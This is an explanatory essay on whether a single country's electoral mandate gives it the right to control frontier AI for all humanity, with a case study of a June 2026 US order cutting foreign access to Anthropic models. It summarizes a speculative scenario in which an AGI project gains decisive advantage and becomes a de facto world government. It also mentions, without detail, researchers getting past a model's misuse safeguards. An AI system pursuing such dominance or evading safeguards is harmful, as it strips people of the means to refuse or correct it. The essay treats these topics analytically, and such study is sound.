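# Can one country's voters authorize their government to hold advanced AI in trust for all humanity?

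## What a country claims when it offers to steward AI for everyone

A few companies, most of them in the United States, build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and people in nearly every country use it or live with its effects. Only American citizens elect the government that regulates the U.S. companies. Political philosophers have long asked what gives a government the right to rule its own people. AI raises the less familiar question of whether a government with that right may also control a technology on behalf of people in other countries who depend on it.

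### Who builds frontier AI and whom it reaches

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Building one takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, so where the chips are is a fair guide to where the capability is. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Stanford's AI institute counted 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country (Stanford HAI, 2026). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from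 63% in early 2024.

This makes control unusually easy for one government, because Washington can give instructions to a few firms already under its laws without conquering territory or negotiating a treaty. But the United States depends heavily on one foreign company, Taiwan's TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

Advanced AI affects people far beyond the country where it is owned. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that a single model from the company had reached hundreds of millions of people. Whoever decides which requests such a model refuses, what tests it must pass before release and who may subscribe to it decides for users in Lagos as well as Chicago. People who never use such a model also have a stake, because a cyberattack planned with its help could spread beyond the country that licensed the model. The UN Secretary-General,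 António Guterres, said in February 2026 that "AI does not stop at borders," as Common Dreams reported. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist Aditya Vashistha complains that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed.

### Legitimacy, authority and justified power

That complaint is about legitimacy, a word with two meanings that people often don't distinguish. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) define legitimacy in the moral sense as the right to rule, and in the sociological sense as the widespread belief that an institution has that right. When people argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate, they are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what most people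 think of it.

A government might convince the whole world that it is fit to keep AI and still have no right to do so, or it might have the right and be widely resented. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarizes, the sociologist Max Weber traced sociological legitimacy, the belief that a regime is legitimate, to tradition, the charisma of its rulers and trust in the legality of its rules. This helps explain why people obey but doesn't settle whether they should. A poll of foreign opinion about American AI policy also measures sociological legitimacy. Drawing a moral conclusion from the poll requires a further premise, for instance that nobody may rule people who refuse to have them as rulers.

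Benefiting people does not establish that an institution is legitimate either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that one can sensibly ask whether an institution that serves one's interests is legitimate. If American laboratories used AI to cure malaria and gave the cure away, the people it saved would have every reason to be grateful, but they could still question whether Washington had a right to decide for them. But an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they would have none to support. So a critic who shows that one country's control of AI would be unfair in some respect has not yet shown that it would be illegitimate, and the right response may be to reform it.

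A second distinction matters even more here, and a car accident illustrates it. Two cars collide on a country road, leaving injured people on the asphalt. A passer-by waves oncoming traffic around the wreck. She does nothing wrong, and drivers have good reason to follow her signals because doing so keeps them from hitting anyone. Suppose she then points one driver down a farm track for no reason he can see, while the far lane is plainly clear. He may use his own judgment and take the lane. A police officer then relieves her and points the next driver down the same track. This driver ought to take it, whether or not he can see why.

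The passer-by has justified power, meaning that she may direct the traffic though nobody need have a duty to obey her. The officer has authority, which is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply, or at least not to interfere. Philosophers say that the officer's signal gives drivers a "content-independent" reason, one that holds whatever the merits of the particular instruction. His authority has limits, so he cannot order anyone to drive into a crowd. A driver who shoved the passer-by aside would also do wrong, but because it would endanger the injured, and it would not be wrong if her signals were making things worse.

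According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), some theorists count even the bare permission to issue and enforce directives as a kind of political authority, while others reserve the term for a power to impose duties. Buchanan and Keohane include both elements in legitimacy. They hold that a legitimate institution is justified in making its rules, and that the people under those rules have content-independent reasons to follow them or at least not to interfere with others who do.

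Outsiders most often owe the weaker duty, non-interference. Foreign governments do not have to obey a legitimate state's tax law, but they must not sabotage its tax offices. A state with a commanding position in AI may ask for something similar. It needs foreigners not to steal its models, not to smuggle its chips and perhaps not to build a rival, but it will seldom need them to follow orders. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of that country's total computing power. The smuggling broke American export law. Whether Chinese buyers also had a moral duty to respect that law depends on whether the United States has authority over what they may own, and showing that the export controls were wise would not be enough to establish that authority.

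### Three grades of control

"Controlling AI" covers several activities that bind different people. The mildest is domestic regulation, in which a state sets rules for AI companies on its own territory, such as a law that forbids a developer to release a model until it has passed a safety test. Anthropic itself favors letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Such a law also affects foreigners, since they won't get a model that fails the test, but it imposes no obligations on them.

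Access control goes further, because a state decides which people abroad may use the technology. The United States barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models for eighteen days in June 2026, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert (2026). The purpose of such a measure is to exclude outsiders. This difference can be hard to see in the law, because an export ban is an ordinary domestic statute. When President Harry Truman asked Congress for atomic energy legislation in October 1945, he divided the problem into domestic and international parts and put the rules on imports and exports in the domestic part (Truman Library, 1945).

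A state has decisive control when its lead is so large that the rest of the world cannot refuse its decisions. No state has this today. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, calls it a "decisive strategic advantage" and defines it as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination." The paper's scenario begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If AGI then speeds up its own improvement, the project that built it might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing a comparable system. The project would then be a de facto world government.

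Forethought calls these examples speculative, and the outcome depends on how fast the improvement is, how long it lasts and how little the leading project needs from outsiders. Other countries might also keep the balance of power by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply. A country with 72% of recent computing power has a big lead, but not yet enough power to stop other countries from refusing its terms.

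The grades matter because a justification that works for one may fail for the next. A national mandate is the authorization a government is said to receive by winning a fair election among its own citizens. Under domestic regulation, the people who gave the authorization and those who must follow the rules are largely the same, apart from resident foreigners and some foreign-owned firms. Access control lacks that overlap, although the people it excludes can still turn to another supplier or try to build their own models. Decisive control removes those alternatives too. Showing that an American election entitles the US government to license a laboratory in California therefore doesn't show that it entitles that government to shut out users in Jakarta, let alone to decide what Indonesia may build.

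A country could also move from one grade to another without a vote. In Forethought's scenario, the leading project grows into its position as the technology improves. Voters might elect a government to regulate AI companies and find, before its term ended, that it held much greater power.

### What stewardship adds to possession

Stewardship, or trusteeship, means controlling something for the benefit of others as well as oneself. A state can have the chips, the laboratories and legal power over the companies without saying what they are for. If it calls itself a steward, it makes a claim about their purpose and accepts a standard that it can fail to meet. An owner who lets his orchard rot may be foolish, but a steward who does so wrongs the people he was keeping it for, and they have grounds to complain.

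The clearest official statement of such a claim was about the atomic bomb. On August 9, 1945, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Harry Truman (1945) announced in his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* that the United States, Britain and Canada would keep the secret of the bomb until someone found a way to control it. He then claimed more than possession, saying, "We must constitute ourselves trustees of this new force," to prevent its misuse and turn it to the service of mankind. In a speech that October, which TIME reported, he called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust" and said that the thoughtful people of the world knew the trust would not be violated.

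Truman's wording shows how much a claim of stewardship can leave out. The trustees were to appoint themselves, so the beneficiaries had no part in choosing them. When he said that the world trusted America, he was claiming sociological legitimacy, and he gave no evidence for it. He also acknowledged that America would benefit. In the message to Congress he spoke of "the future welfare of humanity," and when he listed the aims of the proposed Atomic Energy Commission he put the national welfare first and world peace third. This is consistent with stewardship, which lets the steward benefit too, but it raises the question of what happens when the two aims conflict.

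A claim to lead is weaker than a claim to steward, and recent American statements on AI are mostly claims to lead. In September 2026, President Donald Trump vowed that the United States would lead in "super intelligence" and that "globalists" would never control it, according to Ward Clark's *Trump* (2026), a piece for the conservative site RedState. At a summit in New Delhi that February, his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A government can say both things without promising foreigners anything. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) comes a little closer to stewardship when it refers to "empowering global allies" through American technology, but an offer to supply allies is not a commitment to hold the technology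 for everyone. A critic, Steven Cash (2026), attributed a stronger claim to Trump in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, describing him as claiming to be AI's "indispensable guardian."

China, like the United States, seeks to lead on AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). China's government has no mandate from a competitive national election, which is one reason to treat an elected government's claim separately.

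### The question and the main answers to it

The question is whether a fair election in one country gives its government a moral right to control advanced AI on behalf of all humanity, so that people who had no vote are obliged to accept its decisions, or at least not to obstruct them. If it does, that obligation must hold even for people who doubt that the government is deciding well. A government without this right would not necessarily act wrongly whenever it used its power, since the passer-by at the crash had no authority and did nothing wrong.

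One answer is that a national election is enough, because it authorizes a government to act for its country in all the country's affairs, including the control of what its own companies have built. On this view, the government must respect foreigners' interests, but foreigners have no claim to a say in who holds the technology.

Others hold that the mandate does not extend that far and that something else justifies the control. They may point to how faithfully a trustee serves its beneficiaries, the order that a dominant state provides, or the danger that an authoritarian government would otherwise take the lead. They then have to say whether this justification establishes the officer's right to decide or only the passer-by's permission to act.

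The last answer is that only a wider authorization will do, but its supporters disagree about whose. Forethought leans toward a coalition of democratic countries, at least if the first AGI project might end up governing the world. Another candidate is the whole community of states. The United Nations convened all 193 in Geneva in July 2026 for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings 2026). The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, favors a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both states and laboratories. Buchanan and Keohane examined similar standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (the consent of states, the consent of democratic states, and global democracy) and found each inadequate.

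The answer can differ for each grade of control. One could hold that an election entitles the US government to license American laboratories, that the risk of misuse permits it to keep a dangerous model from foreigners who owe it no obedience, and that decisive control would need the agreement of people far outside the United States.

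## What winning an election authorizes a government to do

The case for thinking that one country's election is enough can be set out as a short argument:

1. The government won a fair election among its own citizens.
2. A government that wins a fair election has the right to decide matters of public policy.
3. The control of advanced AI is a matter of public policy.
4. So the government has the right to decide how to control advanced AI, for everyone whom its decisions affect.

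Even if the election was fair and a technology that can help plan a cyberattack is a public matter, the argument has a problem because the words "for everyone whom its decisions affect" appear in its conclusion but in none of its premises. Premise 2, about the right that an election gives, leaves open for whom the winner may decide. If it is limited to the citizens who could take part in the election, most people will accept it, but then the conclusion covers only those citizens too.

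If the premise means that winning an election gives a government the right to decide for everyone its decisions affect, the conclusion follows, but the premise assumes most of what the argument was supposed to prove. It is also hard to believe. India and the United States both elect their governments, and each country's AI policy affects people in the other, so both governments would have the right to decide for Americans and Indians. If the US government ordered a company to withdraw a model and the Indian government ordered it to keep the model running, the company's users in both countries would have a duty to respect contradictory orders.

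A defender could break the tie by pointing out that the company is in California. That is sensible, but it adds a premise about territory, so the fairness of the election no longer explains why Washington's order prevails. The defender could instead ask why a fair election gives anyone authority at all, since the answer might also cover foreigners.

### Why elections confer authority

The oldest answer is that a government's authority comes from consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that nobody comes under political power without agreeing to it, and that people who never said so agree tacitly by living in a country and enjoying its protection. A modern version holds that people who vote agree to abide by the result, which would explain why the losers must obey. David Hume objected that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave does not consent by staying. He compared this to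 claiming that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Consent is a shaky basis for authority even at home, and a weaker one abroad. A user in Lagos has neither voted in an American election nor lived under American protection. She may have accepted a company's terms of service, but those cover her use of its product, not which government should control the technology. If one government had decisive control of advanced AI, she could not even refuse its authority, because no country would be beyond its reach.

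Some researchers hold that nobody may build a superintelligent AI without explicit consent from all humanity, according to Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether such an AI could ever hold legitimate authority. No national election could meet that standard. But if every individual has to agree, no global election could meet it either, so the standard counts against wider authorizations as much as against a national one.

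The philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in equality instead. In Rost's summary, Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways they can recognize as equal. Citizens disagree about what justice demands, and an equal vote gives each of them the same say in settling the disagreement. On this account, an American who loses the vote on an AI licensing law should obey it even if she thinks it mistaken, because breaking it would put her judgment above that of fellow citizens who had as much say as she did.

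Christiano's account doesn't explain why an Indonesian developer should obey the American law. He had no say in making it, so he doesn't claim a bigger say than anyone else by ignoring it. The account does support a duty not to interfere in what Americans decide about their own affairs, because a foreigner who tampered with their election or sabotaged their licensing office would override the equal say they have among themselves. But foreigners dispute that a model with hundreds of millions of users is only Americans' affair. The all-affected principle would give those foreigners a vote too, which would replace the national mandate rather than defend it.

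The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers the strongest case for authority over non-citizens, because it doesn't require votes, citizenship or residence. On this account, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Suppose American testers find that a model gives working help with making a dangerous pathogen, and that they can't publish the evidence without spreading the instructions. A university in Nairobi uses the model and already has a reason to keep such help away from its students. Since the university can't see the test results, it will act on that reason more reliably if it stops using the model when Washington orders it to. On Raz's account, Washington could then have authority over the university in this matter.

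This route has conditions, the first of which is that an order must serve the reasons of the people expected to obey it. Withdrawing a dangerous model may serve everyone, but keeping a safe model from foreign firms to protect an American lead gives those firms no reason to comply. The US government describes its own aims mostly in national terms. On its web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, it announces "a race to achieve global dominance" and promises a golden age "for the American people." An order that is good for Americans can also be good for Kenyans, but the government would have to show this for each order.

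The government must also do better than the people it directs would do by themselves, and whether it does depends on the person and the subject. Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be under the government's authority on drug safety. Similarly, a country with a capable testing institute might owe Washington less deference on AI than a country without one. Washington could also have authority over biological risks but none over what a chatbot may tell children about religion, because on some subjects it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Rost makes a related point, that a community may reasonably keep a decision that a higher level of government would make more efficiently, because self-government is valuable in its own right. Raz's account therefore gives a state authority over some people on some questions, which is much less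 than a general right to control AI.

Finally, people need some way to tell whether the conditions hold. They don't have to follow the authority's reasoning, but Rost stresses that they must be able to assess its track record independently. This is hard with AI, because much of the evidence about dangerous models is secret and a prevented disaster leaves no trace. Foreigners would need published results, or inspectors of their own with access to the tests. In a poll reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of American registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. The poll measures confidence, so it can't prove that the government's record is bad. No state has ever had decisive control, so there is no record of it to assess.

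Some philosophers, including David Estlund, reject this way of arguing. Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to rule. A doctor may know what her patient should eat and still have no right to command him. Raz's defenders can answer that the patient mostly risks his own health, while a university that keeps using the dangerous model risks other people's lives. That answer is good when the danger is a pathogen, but it is much weaker for the many decisions about AI that concern how a society wants to live.

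Even where Raz's account succeeds in justifying a government's authority, it doesn't rely on the government having been elected. If an unelected ministry in Beijing had the better record on biological risks, the ministry would have the stronger claim to authority under this account. Elections might still help indirectly, because voters who can dismiss a government give it a motive to fix mistakes that hurt them. But those voters have less reason to punish mistakes that hurt a university in Nairobi. This argument therefore defends American control by its results, and a national mandate is at most weak evidence that those results will be good for foreigners.

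### Whether voters chose an AI policy

Politicians often use "mandate" in a stronger sense, to mean that the voters approved a particular policy. The political scientist Robert Dahl attacked this idea in "The Myth of the Mandate," a lecture in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988; article version, "Myth of the Presidential Mandate," 1990). He traced it to Andrew Jackson, who claimed popular backing for his fight against the Bank of the United States, and to Woodrow Wilson, who held that the president alone speaks for the whole nation.

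Dahl broke the theory into four claims: an election gives the winner legal authority; it shows which candidate the largest number of voters preferred; it shows that a clear majority preferred the winner because of his policies and want him to carry them out; and the president should therefore prevail when he and Congress disagree about policy. Dahl accepted the first two claims. He doubted that an election result can show why voters preferred the winner, and without that evidence the president has no special claim over Congress.

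Even landslides, the best cases for the theory, give it little support. Dahl drew on Stanley Kelley's analysis of surveys from 1964 and 1972, when Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon won in landslides. Large majorities of the people who cared about certain issues supported some of the winners' major policies, but no more than 21% of respondents named any one of those policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party. If landslides are such weak evidence of what voters want on issues that candidates debated for months, an ordinary win is very weak evidence of who they think should control AI.

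The midterm elections of November 2026 are a fairer test, since AI did come up in the campaigns. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, cites the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes AI data centers as a major factor for over half of voters. Both can be true, because an issue can matter to someone without deciding their vote. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

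Candidates for governor who took a hard line on data centers won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But people who voted for them were also voting on the rest of their platforms. Local ballot measures came closest to giving an instruction, because voters answered a policy question directly. The side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 such contests, Mills reports. Those results clearly show what voters want built near them, but they have no bearing on who may use a model in Jakarta, for example.

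*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that the same elections gave Democrats control of Congress. Donald Trump remained president, so each side can now say that the people sent it to Washington. Dahl held that no elected leader is "uniquely privileged to say what an election means."

Kelley thought that surveys could supply what election results leave out. On AI, American surveys agree to an unusual degree:

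- **Pace.** In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said that AI is developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The majority included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.
- **Danger.** Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
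- **Rules.** In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Asked what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, warns that answers can shift a lot with the wording of a question, so he compared five surveys. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option, 37% chose it, but more people were negative than positive in all five surveys. The 73% who are concerned about survival don't necessarily think extinction is likely, since someone who is "somewhat concerned" may think it a remote possibility.

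Americans surveyed about AI tend to favor caution, which puts them at odds with the president, but a survey does not authorize a government to act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. About eight in ten Americans rate keeping AI under human control as highly important, while slightly fewer than half say the same of competition with China. Labow reports that 31% approve of how Trump is handling AI and 39% trust neither party to handle it well. Nor does a person's support for slower AI development show whether they want the American government to hold AI on behalf of people in other countries, such as Kenya.

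The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal think that democracies skipped an even earlier question, whether to build AGI at all. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024), they complain that public debate has been about guardrails while a few people at a few companies make that decision. They want a democratic "greenlight" before AGI is built. Mandate theory supports a similar requirement. In Kelley's statement of it, which Dahl quotes, governments should not undertake major innovations, except in emergencies, before the electorate has had a chance to consider them. Taking decisive control of AI would clearly be such an innovation.

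### Judgment on matters no voter foresaw

One reply is that voters elect people to use their judgment, including on matters nobody foresaw. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke refused to put his constituents' opinions above his own judgment. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin suggested that representatives bound by instructions could not make the compromises that legislation usually needs. Dahl himself thought that an election gives a president the authority to seek the policies he favors "by constitutional means," whether or not the voters had those policies in mind.

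The history of the atomic bomb strongly supports this reply. Americans elected Harry Truman vice president in November 1944, when almost none of them had heard of the bomb. Nine months later, as president, he declared the United States one of its trustees. Few people would say he lacked authority over the bomb because voters had never discussed it. By the same reasoning, a government can regulate AI laboratories on its own territory even if it never campaigned on AI.

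It is reasonable to trust representatives with unforeseen matters partly because voters can judge them afterwards. If Congress passes a bad licensing rule for AI models, voters can replace its members and the next Congress can repeal the rule. But a government might learn, eighteen months before an election, that a new system would give it decisive control and that it has a few weeks to act. If it goes ahead, appalled voters could throw it out at the election, assuming a government with so much power still lets them. Their new government could apologize and offer to share power, but by then other countries would have lost their means of refusing, and it might not be able to restore them.

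A defensible rule is that the less voters can undo a decision, the less their earlier vote can count as authorizing it. For a decision that is hard to undo, the government needs either specific approval beforehand or a course that leaves later voters as free as possible. It would be too strict to bar governments from ever taking an irreversible step on the strength of an ordinary election. They already make such decisions without asking voters first, as when they go to war, and waiting can also be irreversible if a rival takes the lead in the meantime. An exception for emergencies fits the rule if it covers only temporary measures. An emergency might justify suspending a model for a few weeks while Congress considers the matter, but it can't justify permanent control.

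None of this helps people abroad, who can't vote the government out even if its decisions are reversible. In the 1760s, American colonists objected that Parliament taxed them although they elected none of its members. British ministers answered that Parliament represented the colonists "virtually," because its members considered the good of the whole empire. The colonists replied that members of Parliament never had to face them at an election, and that taxing America spared taxpayers in Britain. The same objection would apply to an American government that controlled AI on behalf of Kenyans. It might judge their interests well, but if it didn't, Kenyans couldn't vote it out, and the Americans who could might benefit from the mistake.

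## Authority over people abroad and the June 2026 order on foreign users

States often make rules for people who have no vote in their elections. A German tourist who speeds in Texas must pay the fine, and a Mexican grower who sells avocados in Chicago must meet American food standards. International lawyers call this power jurisdiction, and they have argued for at least a century about how far it extends. Their answers show what governments have been willing to accept from each other, but they don't decide who has a moral right to govern, since governments made the rules on jurisdiction mainly to avoid interfering with one another.

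### When a state may make rules for people abroad

Making a rule and enforcing it are separate powers. A state can apply its rules to people abroad if it has a recognized connection with the person or the conduct, but it can't enforce them in another country without that country's consent. France may punish a French citizen for a murder in Brazil, but French police can't arrest him in São Paulo unless Brazil agrees.

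The least disputed connection is territory, which lets a state regulate whatever happens on its soil, including what foreigners do there. Nationality lets it regulate its own citizens and companies elsewhere, which is why Americans living in Paris still file U.S. tax returns. A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has effects at home. In 1945 an American appeals court applied U.S. antitrust law to a Canadian company that had joined an aluminum cartel in Europe, because the cartel was meant to affect American imports and did. A state may also protect its vital interests, such as by punishing a foreigner who forges its currency abroad, even before the money is spent.

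Lawyers argue most about whether effects within a country give it jurisdiction over conduct abroad, because almost anything can have effects almost anywhere. If effects alone were enough, nearly every country could regulate a laboratory in California.

The classic case on these limits began in August 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. France argued that Turkey needed a rule allowing it to try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, split six to six in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for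 Turkey. The court held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission, but that at home it has wide freedom to apply its laws to people and events abroad unless a specific rule prohibits this.

On that permissive view, the US government may make rules about who uses American AI unless a critic can find a rule against it. Many lawyers think the government should instead have to show that it has the authority. *Lotus* also provides no way to decide between two states' conflicting orders. The judgment had a narrower basis as well, because the court treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, which meant that the deaths had legally happened in Turkey. In 1958 governments rejected the result as well as the reasoning, agreeing that after a collision at sea only the ship's own state or the accused person's state may prosecute. Three judges of the world court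 wrote in 2002 that *Lotus* was the "high water mark of laissez-faire" in international relations. The more common view today is that a state needs a genuine connection with whatever it regulates.

Even the permissive view doesn't give a state moral authority over foreigners. Under that view, other governments have no legal complaint when Washington makes a rule about foreigners, but that alone doesn't give a programmer in Nairobi a duty to obey it. Similarly, drivers don't have to obey a passer-by directing traffic at a crash merely because nobody has forbidden her to do so.

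### How export controls work

An export control requires a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Much of the system is ordinary territorial jurisdiction. For example, an American company needs a license to ship certain machines from an American port.

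The system also covers "reexports," in which a buyer abroad sends an American item on to another country. In 1982 the Reagan administration used such rules to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so using an American design in a compressor didn't put a French manufacturer under American law. Britain and France ordered companies to honor their contracts, and the administration withdrew the measures that November.

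Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Under this rule, an engineer in Seattle who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India has exported them to India. The rule doesn't cover releases to permanent residents.

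The U.S. Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company overnight through a private "is informed" letter. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

It is less clear whether any of this covers an AI model. The Biden administration wrote a rule to control model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration dropped it. Ordinary customers never receive the weights anyway. They send a question, and the company's computers run the model and return an answer. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that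 using software remotely is not an export.

The government could reply that giving access might amount to giving away the technology, because a rival could collect enough answers to train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. It could also reply that an answer containing working attack code might itself be controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, but pointed out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Its members presumably thought existing law didn't already do this.

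### The order of June 12

Anthropic had introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026. Because the model was very good at finding flaws in software, the company offered it only to selected companies and agencies, which could use it to repair their own systems. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse.

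Researchers then found a way around one of those safeguards. The finding reportedly came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive passed it to the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls with senior officials. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that one official later described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours."

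At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

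Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but the order was much broader and also cut off people like a Canadian nurse or a Kenyan student. This breadth might have had a practical purpose, because a Russian intelligence officer could sign up as a Canadian, though he could as easily sign up as an American.

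Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also objected that the order did not follow the kind of statutory process the company favors for blocking unsafe models. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter, warning that the order took good tools away from defenders.

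Many observers suspected that the administration's dispute with Anthropic was a further motive, though officials did not give it as one. Rennolds recounts in *Why Anthropic is halting access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that in February, after Anthropic objected to certain military uses of its technology, Trump told federal agencies to stop using it. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. This evidence is circumstantial, and later events weaken it somewhat. Within two weeks OpenAI was also limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, so Washington was not worried about Anthropic alone.

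On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted" organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. He also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with U.S. interests (Bove, 2026). A standard based on U.S. interests gives foreigners little assurance about how Washington would weigh theirs next time.

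### What happened to the "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7 met at Evian in France three days after the order. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognized the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He pleaded with Washington to share the technology with other democracies and promised more money for French AI in case it refused. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, appealed to "mutual interest," since Europeans and Americans already rely on each other's technology and financial systems. The week before, Mark Carney's government in Canada had published an AI strategy in which it promised to give Canadians a choice of AI tools through alliances with like-minded countries. India attended as a guest, and The National named the founder of Sarvam, an Indian AI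 company, as India's representative among the technology executives.

In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council more bluntly described the order as a step toward making such cut-offs normal. The Council wanted Europe to build its own computing capacity and frontier models and to recruit engineers from abroad. It also worried that talk of existential risk was helping a handful of companies and governments keep the best models to themselves.

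Most of these leaders asked for access or planned to rely on it less, and they spent little time disputing Washington's right to issue the order. This is weak evidence that they accepted its authority, because people also bargain politely with suppliers whose power they resent.

The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that G7 leaders at the summit discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, from the ban and give them access to American frontier models. In a joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked officials to study AI's effects on financial stability and jobs. But RUSI, a British defense institute, judged in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

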